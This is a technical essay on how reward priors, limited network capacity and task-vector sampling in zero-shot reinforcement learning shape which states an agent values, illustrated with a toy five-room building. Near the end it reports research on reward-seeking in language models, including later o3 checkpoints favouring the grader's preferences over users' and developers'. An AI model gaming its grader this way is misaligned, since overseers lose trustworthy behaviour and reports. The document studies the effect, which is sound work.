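Linear rewards count extremes and ignore everything in between. Put the rooms back at their positions on the wall, with a, b and c at −1, 0 and 1 and d and e at −3 and 3, and let the reward be the position times a slope drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the slope is positive, the best room is the one furthest to the right, and if it is negative, the one furthest to the left. The average size of the slope is 0.80, so

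$$\text{L scores } 0.80\times 1 = 0.80,\qquad \text{R scores } 0.80\times 3 = 2.39$$

where the second figure uses the unrounded average. Room b contributes nothing, and neither would a hundred more rooms between a and c. At the fork, the best room is always d or e, so going to L is never the best first move unless the slope is exactly zero. With the coefficients that Frans and colleagues use, both scores are smaller but the ratio is still 3 to 1.

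A hub's score here is proportional to the distance between its outermost rooms. If d and e were at 2 and 3 instead, R's score would fall to 0.40 and L would lead, although R would still have the room furthest from the centre. With several coordinates, the units also matter. Measuring height in centimetres and width in metres would make a difference in height count a hundred times as much as the same difference in width. In a maze task, Frans and colleagues left the agent's position out of the linear rewards because the scale of the coordinates made training unstable. As a result, the linear part of their prior didn't make any place in that maze valuable for its location.

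### Random networks

The second family consists of small neural networks with random weights. Each has 32 hidden units with tanh activations, and its output, clipped to between −1 and 1, is the reward.

Flattening reduces the advantage of extreme positions. With a single hidden unit and no constant term, the reward at position x is v · tanh(wx), where v and w are random weights. The best room is still at one end. If w is 0.1, the reward is nearly linear and R's score is 2.9 times L's. If w is 1, tanh gives 0.76 at position 1 and 0.995 at position 3, so R's score is only 1.3 times L's. For very large w, the two hubs have nearly equal scores.

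With one hidden unit, the reward always rises or falls along the whole wall. Several units with constant terms can produce a peak in the middle, which can make room b the best choice. How often this happens depends on the size of the random weights, so that size is part of the prior. Large weights make rewards vary sharply from place to place, so neighbouring rooms differ, which favours the hub with more rooms. Small weights bring back the preference for extremes.

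### Mixing priors

The third family is goal-reaching, where the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. Goals are drawn from the same mixture of current, future and random states as in the later method of Choi and colleagues. Frans and colleagues don't scale the reward by 1/ρ, so rooms that are common in the data count for more. They call their overall mixture of reward families "somewhat ad hoc" and leave open whether a best general choice exists.

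Ollivier also recommends mixing priors, since a mixture is more likely to cover the real tasks. A state's average optimal value under a mixture is the weighted average of its values under the components. The ranking of states is therefore easy to calculate, but it also depends on the size of each component's rewards.

L scores 3 and R scores 2 on scaled goals, while L scores 0.80 and R scores 2.39 on linear rewards. In an equal mixture of the two, L averages 1.90 and R averages 2.20. If all the linear rewards are halved, L averages 1.70 and R averages 1.60, so L ranks higher. Halving the rewards changes the ranking without changing the best policy for each reward function, as did raising d's reward from 1 to 10.

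A prior can also be a list of example reward functions. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) starts from a supplied set of reward functions and trains a network to find basis functions whose weighted sums give each function in the set. The weights serve as the task vector. This works for any new reward function that is a weighted sum of the training functions. The method for calculating the weights treats all parts of the state space equally and corrects for uneven data, so it avoids the bias towards common states that affects least squares.

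The choice of example reward functions affects which states look valuable. If the supplied functions reward only states a, b or c, the building blocks can be zero in d and e. A request to go to d then produces the same task vector as a request with no reward. L scores higher than R on average over the supplied functions because none of them rewards a state behind R.

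## What limited capacity and task variety do to the ranking

Most rankings of L and R so far assume that the agent has an optimal policy for every reward function, so the prior only affects how the results are averaged. A real network has a fixed number of weights, a limited training budget and a task vector of perhaps 50 numbers. At some point it can't improve on one task without getting worse at another.

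Write θ for the network's weights and J_r(θ) for the return it earns on reward function r. Training tries to raise the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\text{prior}}\big[J_r(\theta)\big]$$

so a gain on one task justifies an equal loss on another only if the first task is more probable. A rare task can still win if its rewards are large enough, because each gain counts in proportion to its probability times its size.

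Suppose the agent in the building can remember routes to only three rooms and fails whenever its goal is one of the other two. If a, b and c have probability 0.1 each and d and e have 0.35 each, the agent should remember d, e and one of the others. L's score then falls from 0.3 to 0.1, while R's stays at 0.7. If a, b and c each have a reward of 10 instead of 1, the agent should remember those three instead, and R's score falls from 0.7 to 0.

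With equally likely goals and equal rewards, any three routes are as good as any other three. Three of the ten possible sets of routes include both of R's rooms and only one of L's, and in those sets R is ahead by 0.4 to 0.2. Which set the agent ends up with may depend only on the random numbers it started from.

### A single feature

Ollivier analyses an extreme case of limited capacity, in which the task vector is one number, z, and each state has one feature, φ(s). The prior is Gaussian, meaning that the rewards of all states are jointly normal, as they are under white noise. The agent's average score is then

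$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_z}}\big[\varphi(s)\,z\big]$$

where d_{π_z} is the share of discounted time that the policy π_z spends in each state. Training raises this score by improving the policies and the feature together.

The policy π_z maximises the reward φ(s)z. If z is positive, the policy goes to the state with the highest φ(s) and stays there, and if z is negative, it goes to the state with the lowest.

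The feature then changes so that φ(s)z increases in the states the policy visits. This raises the feature in the state where it was already highest if z is positive, and lowers it where it was already lowest if z is negative. Positive and negative z are equally likely, so on average the highest value rises, the lowest falls and the rest don't change. Ollivier calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic.

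Only the relative sizes of the features matter, because doubling all of them halves the typical size of z. As a feature's highest and lowest values move apart, its other values become negligible in comparison. In the limit, the feature is positive in one state, negative in another and zero everywhere else.

The analysis assumes that the agent can jump directly from any state to any other. It also holds approximately if the agent can reach every state and stay there and the discount factor is close to 1, because travel time then hardly counts. Ollivier ignores ties between states for the highest or lowest feature, which are unstable in practice. An agent choosing among the five rooms at the fork roughly meets these conditions, but an agent in a hub doesn't, since it can't reach the rooms behind the other hub.

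Suppose training from the fork ends with a feature of +1 at a, −1 at d and 0 elsewhere, and let z be standard normal. An agent in L goes to a when z is positive and to b or c when z is negative, so it gets the larger of z and 0. An agent in R goes to d when z is negative and to e when z is positive, so it gets the larger of −z and 0. Both average 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. L's extra state no longer gives it an advantage, because the agent can't tell b from c.

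The result depends on where the two nonzero values end up:

| Rooms with a nonzero feature | Number of pairs | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both behind L | 3 | 0.80 | 0 |
| One behind each hub | 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both behind R | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

If all five rooms are equally common and the initial features are random, each of the ten pairs is equally likely. Over many training runs, L then averages 0.48 and R averages 0.32, the familiar ratio of 3 to 2. But in most runs the two hubs have equal value, and in one run out of ten L has a value of zero.

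The single number also lowers L's score more than R's. If the rooms' own rewards are standard normal, an agent given all of them averages 0.85 from L and 0.56 from R. An agent given only the comparison between a and d averages 0.28 from either hub, which is a third of the full score for L and half for R.

### Which two states the prior selects

With one feature, the agent in effect compares the rewards of two states and goes to the better one. From the fork, under white noise, comparing rooms i and j earns

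$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho(i)}+\frac{1}{\rho(j)}}$$

where ρ is the data distribution. The score is highest when i and j are the two rarest rooms, because white noise gives rare states more variable rewards. If a, b and c each make up 0.3 of the data and d and e each make up 0.05, the best feature compares d with e. R then scores 2.52, as much as it would with unlimited capacity, but L's score falls from 1.55 to 0. If a, b and c each make up 0.1 instead, the best feature compares two of them, which gives L 1.78 and R nothing. Limited capacity turns white noise's preference for one hub into a complete neglect of the other.

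Training may not find the best pair of rooms. The room whose feature starts highest keeps gaining, even if comparing two other rooms would earn more reward.

Ollivier reaches the same conclusion for smooth Gaussian priors, although smoothness affects which two states the agent compares. Neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards, so comparing them is less informative than comparing distant ones. In the building, under the Dirichlet prior with equally common rooms, rooms behind the same hub tend to have more similar rewards than rooms behind different hubs. The best feature therefore compares one room behind L with one behind R, and the hubs tie.

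A single number is much more useful under a goal-reaching prior, because each goal can have its own z and its own policy, as when the feature was a room's position. L keeps its full lead. A feature that was zero in three rooms would give all three goals the same z, so training favors keeping the values distinct.

Ollivier treats narrow features as optimal under a Gaussian prior, not as a failure of optimisation, so any objection to them is a reason to doubt that the prior resembles the real tasks. Mixing in sparse priors may help, but Ollivier leaves open how much. Using more features also helps. Under white noise with even data, four features are enough to compare all five rooms and restore L's lead of 3 to 2, but a robot with a continuous range of positions has far more than five states to tell apart.

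### Training on one family of rewards or several

Experiments by Frans and colleagues in 2024 show how such trade-offs affect a trained network. Their standard agent learns from an equal mixture of goals, linear rewards and random networks. They also trained agents on every smaller combination of these families. Each agent had the same total training budget, so the standard agent practised a third as many goal-reaching tasks as an agent trained on goals alone.

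The agents controlled a simulated ant-like robot in a maze. The tests asked it to reach various locations, to move in a given direction, to maximise rewards from a noise generator, and to follow three hand-designed paths. Higher scores are better:

| Training rewards | Goals | Directions | Noise | Paths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |
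| Goals | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Linear | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Random networks | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
| Goals and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| Goals and networks | 52.0 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 |
| Linear and networks | 8.0 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |

Adding the other two reward families lowered the agent's score on goals by 17 points. Frans and colleagues conclude that their method can combine reward families without losing performance, but this is true only of the average. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the drop on goals comes from limited capacity and how much from less practice.

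Sharing a network can also help. The agent trained on both goals and linear rewards did better on directions than the agent trained only on linear rewards, even though it had half as much practice on linear rewards. The contribution of the random networks is less clear, because leaving them out lowered the average by only 0.4, far less than the uncertainty of about 7 on each figure.

The average in the last column weights each family of tests equally, which is a choice of prior. The agent trained only on goals has a higher average than the standard agent if goal-reaching gets more than about two-thirds of the weight and the other three families split the rest equally.

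In the building, training on one family of rewards and testing on another can remove L's lead. Suppose the rooms are back at their positions along the wall, with a, b and c at −1, 0 and 1 and d and e at −3 and 3. An agent trained only on linear rewards learns to go from L to a or c, and from R to d or e. It never learns to go to b, even though the door works, because no training task gives it a reason to. If the agent is then tested on five equally likely goals, it can reach only two from each hub, even if it always picks the most suitable policy it has, so both hubs score 0.4.

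Frans and colleagues also compared their standard agent with forward-backward representations. In these tests, simulated robots (a two-legged walker and a cheetah) had to reach particular states or move at particular velocities.

| Test | Mixture of rewards | Forward-backward |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, goals | 94 | 58 |
| Cheetah, goals | 58 | 1 |
| Walker, velocity | 34 | 64 |
| Cheetah, velocity | 20 | 51 |

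The agent trained on the mixture was better at reaching goals, and the forward-backward agent was better at controlling its speed. These differences can't be attributed to their priors alone, because the two methods also use different learning algorithms and different ways of computing the task vector. The mixture agent got 32 labelled states for each new task, and the forward-backward agent got 5,120. A lack of goals in training probably doesn't explain the forward-backward agent's score of 1, because the method that Touati and colleagues describe takes half of its task vectors from goals. The experiments with different reward families are better evidence about priors, since only the training rewards changed.

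### Task vectors taken from behaviour

Much of the training budget can also go to tasks that hardly distinguish one behaviour from another. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue that this happens when a method draws its training task vectors uniformly from a sphere, as many zero-shot methods do.

They describe each policy by its feature occupancy, ψ^π, which works like successor features but is averaged over starting states. The policy's return for a reward φ(s) · z is again ψ^π · z. If the returns of different policies are nearly equal, the agent has trouble finding out which policy is best. For a random z of length 1 in d dimensions, the average variance of the returns across policies is

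$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\psi^\pi\cdot z)\big] \;=\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i$$

where λ₁, ..., λ_d are the variances of the feature occupancies along their principal directions. This follows because a random direction puts an average of 1/d of its squared length on each axis.

Suppose the agent uses 100 features but the five rooms differ in only five of them. On average, 95% of a random task vector's squared length falls on features that have the same value in every room, so the variance of the returns is a twentieth of what it would be with the five useful features alone.

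Bendib and colleagues prove that the average variance shrinks to zero as d grows, if each added feature eventually contributes less and less. They expect training noise to swamp the remaining differences. But the proof depends partly on how task vectors are scaled, since giving them a length of √d instead of 1 would cancel the factor 1/d. The experiments are therefore the stronger argument against random directions.

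Their method replaces the random directions with ones taken from the dataset. It cuts 10,000 segments of random length from the recorded trajectories, adds up the discounted features along each segment, and rescales the result to length 1:

$$z_\tau \;=\; \frac{\sum_t \gamma^t\varphi(s_t)}{\big\|\sum_t \gamma^t\varphi(s_t)\big\|}$$

Among all task vectors of length 1, this one gives the segment its highest reward. The segment may not be the best way to earn that reward, and training can find a better way. The method then fits a smooth probability distribution, a mixture of Gaussians, to the 10,000 vectors and draws training tasks from it. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

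The tests used the walker, the cheetah and a four-legged robot, with four tasks each, such as standing, running, jumping and moving backwards. The training data came from an agent that explored in search of novelty. Across several ways of learning the features, the new task vectors gave higher scores in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar scores in the other two, with an average improvement of 20%. When Bendib and colleagues increased the task vector from 50 numbers to 1,000, agents trained on random directions failed almost completely with the cheetah and the walker, while the new method stayed fairly stable.

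They also compared several ways of drawing the task vectors:

| Source of task vectors | Cheetah | Walker | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole trajectories | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Segments | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Distribution fitted to segments | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Whole trajectories worked badly for the four-legged robot. Bendib and colleagues explain that it struggles to recover from a failure, so most of a trajectory may be the aftermath, which the task vector then rewards. The gain from the fitted distribution is clearest for the cheetah. For the four-legged robot, random directions scored 634 ± 124, and that uncertainty is larger than the improvement.

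### States favoured by behavioural task vectors

The new task vectors should favour states that are common in the data. Suppose the features of the five rooms have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and consider only the part of each trajectory after the agent has entered a room. Every segment in room a then gives the task vector "go to a", and the same holds for the other rooms. The training prior becomes a set of single-room goals, each as likely as its room is common in the data. (This leaves out the fitted distribution, which blends neighbouring task vectors.)

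| Data | Task vectors | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c at 0.1 and d, e at 0.35 | Random directions | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| a, b, c at 0.1 and d, e at 0.35 | Segments | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| a, b, c at 0.3 and d, e at 0.05 | Random directions | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| a, b, c at 0.3 and d, e at 0.05 | Segments | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With segments, a hub's score is the share of room visits that go to rooms behind it, as it was for goals drawn from the data, and the number of doors has no separate effect.

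Similar rooms also affect the two methods differently. When a, b and c have nearly parallel features, R can come out ahead if task vectors are random, as before. But a segment from a still produces a task that an agent in L can complete perfectly and an agent in R can't complete at all, so L's score stays equal to its share of the visits.

Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method may neglect possible but rarely observed behaviour. A user can ask for a rare room, and the request produces the right task vector, but the policy has had little training on it. Tu and colleagues' method can't fix this because it changes only the task vector.

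The tests suit the method, since an exploring robot will at least partly perform movements such as walking and standing. Bendib and colleagues see this as an advantage, because designers usually choose tests that the robot can physically perform. They also tried mixing random directions into their task vectors, which might have protected rarer behaviour. Scores generally fell as the share of random directions grew, but the tests included no rare behaviour, so the scores don't measure what random directions contribute to it.

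### Returns and rankings

Both sets of experiments measure how much reward an agent earns on the test tasks. Neither ranks starting states by their average value over a prior. In the maze experiments by Frans and colleagues, for example, the robot starts every test in the centre, so the scores compare agents that all start in the same state.

Two agents can have the same score from one state and still rank other states in opposite orders. Suppose one agent in the building has learned to reach a, b and c, and another a, d and e. With five equally likely goals, both succeed 60% of the time from the fork. The first succeeds 60% from L and never from R, while the second succeeds 20% from L and 40% from R.

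Frans and colleagues come closest to measuring a ranking. They plot the learned value of each position in the maze for individual reward functions and judge that these values roughly match the expected returns. Averaging many such plots over a stated prior would produce the ranking directly. An experimenter would also have to start the robot in different places and record its actual returns, because a network can learn inflated values for some states. Repeating both steps for each row of the table of reward families would show whether changing the training prior shifts the ranking as the calculations for the building predict.

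### Strategies that work across tasks

Spreading a fixed amount of computing power over more tasks also affects which habits the agent learns. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, studies this in language models. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait (any measurable feature of a model's behaviour) more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that.

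Counting updates shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model gets 1,000 training updates, and in each environment it can succeed either with a trick that works only there or with a strategy that works everywhere. In a single environment, both can get up to 1,000 updates. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each trick gets only 10. The general strategy still gets 1,000 if everything the model learns about it in one environment carries over to the others. If nothing carries over, it gets 10 in each environment and has no advantage. If a tenth carries over, it gets about 109.

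*Physics of RL*, a post with a separate toy model, reaches a similar hypothesis. In the model, a strategy that is very unlikely before training can still dominate afterwards if the training is varied enough. When the strategy's initial probability and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between dominating and not dominating is nearly a straight line. A comment on the post points out that this result depends on reward-seeking transferring between environments more easily than the model can learn the local skills.

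Evidence on whether training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers favoured another. Later versions chose the grader's preferred behaviour more often. Apollo Research also reports that training another model to exploit its grader raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33% to 86%. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. These studies compare models with different amounts or kinds of training, so they don't isolate the effect of task variety. They also measure models' behaviour, not how valuable different states are.

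A strategy that works across many tasks is different from a state that offers many options. In the building, the strategy "find out which room has the reward and go there" works for all five goals. An agent that follows it goes to L for three goals and to R for two, but has no general preference for either hub.

The two can coincide when the agent has to choose a hub before it learns its goal. Suppose there are 100 buildings with different floor plans, and in each building every room is equally likely to be the goal. The rule "choose the hub with more doors" helps in every building, while "turn left" helps only in some. By the count above, varied training should favour the rule about doors. If the agent can see the goal from the start, the same training should instead favour going to whichever hub leads to it.

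Even with a visible goal, a network that shares what it learns between goals can pick up a preference for one hub. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) helps to explain how. It uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. For a trait s that is fixed for each possible output, the equation is

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}(w,s)$$

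where w is the factor by which a training update multiplies an output's probability. A trait spreads if the outputs that have it gain probability, whether or not the trait itself causes their success. In a small simulated policy, traits that were correlated with reward became more common, traits with a negative correlation became rarer, and the equation closely tracked both.

Suppose an agent at the fork turns left half the time and, once in a hub, always picks the correct door if there is one. The covariance between turning left and succeeding is +0.25 when the goal is behind L and −0.25 when it is behind R. With five equally likely goals, the average is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = +0.05. If every update affects how the agent turns for all goals at once, the agent develops a slight habit of turning left, even when the goal is d. With probabilities of 0.1 for a, b and c and 0.35 for d and e,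 the average is −0.1 and the agent develops a habit of turning right.

An agent that learns to tell the goals apart loses the habit of turning one way, because each goal then has its own covariance and its own best turn. If the network is too small or training ends too soon, the agent can keep some of this habit, and the direction it favors depends on whether the training goals were more often behind L or R.
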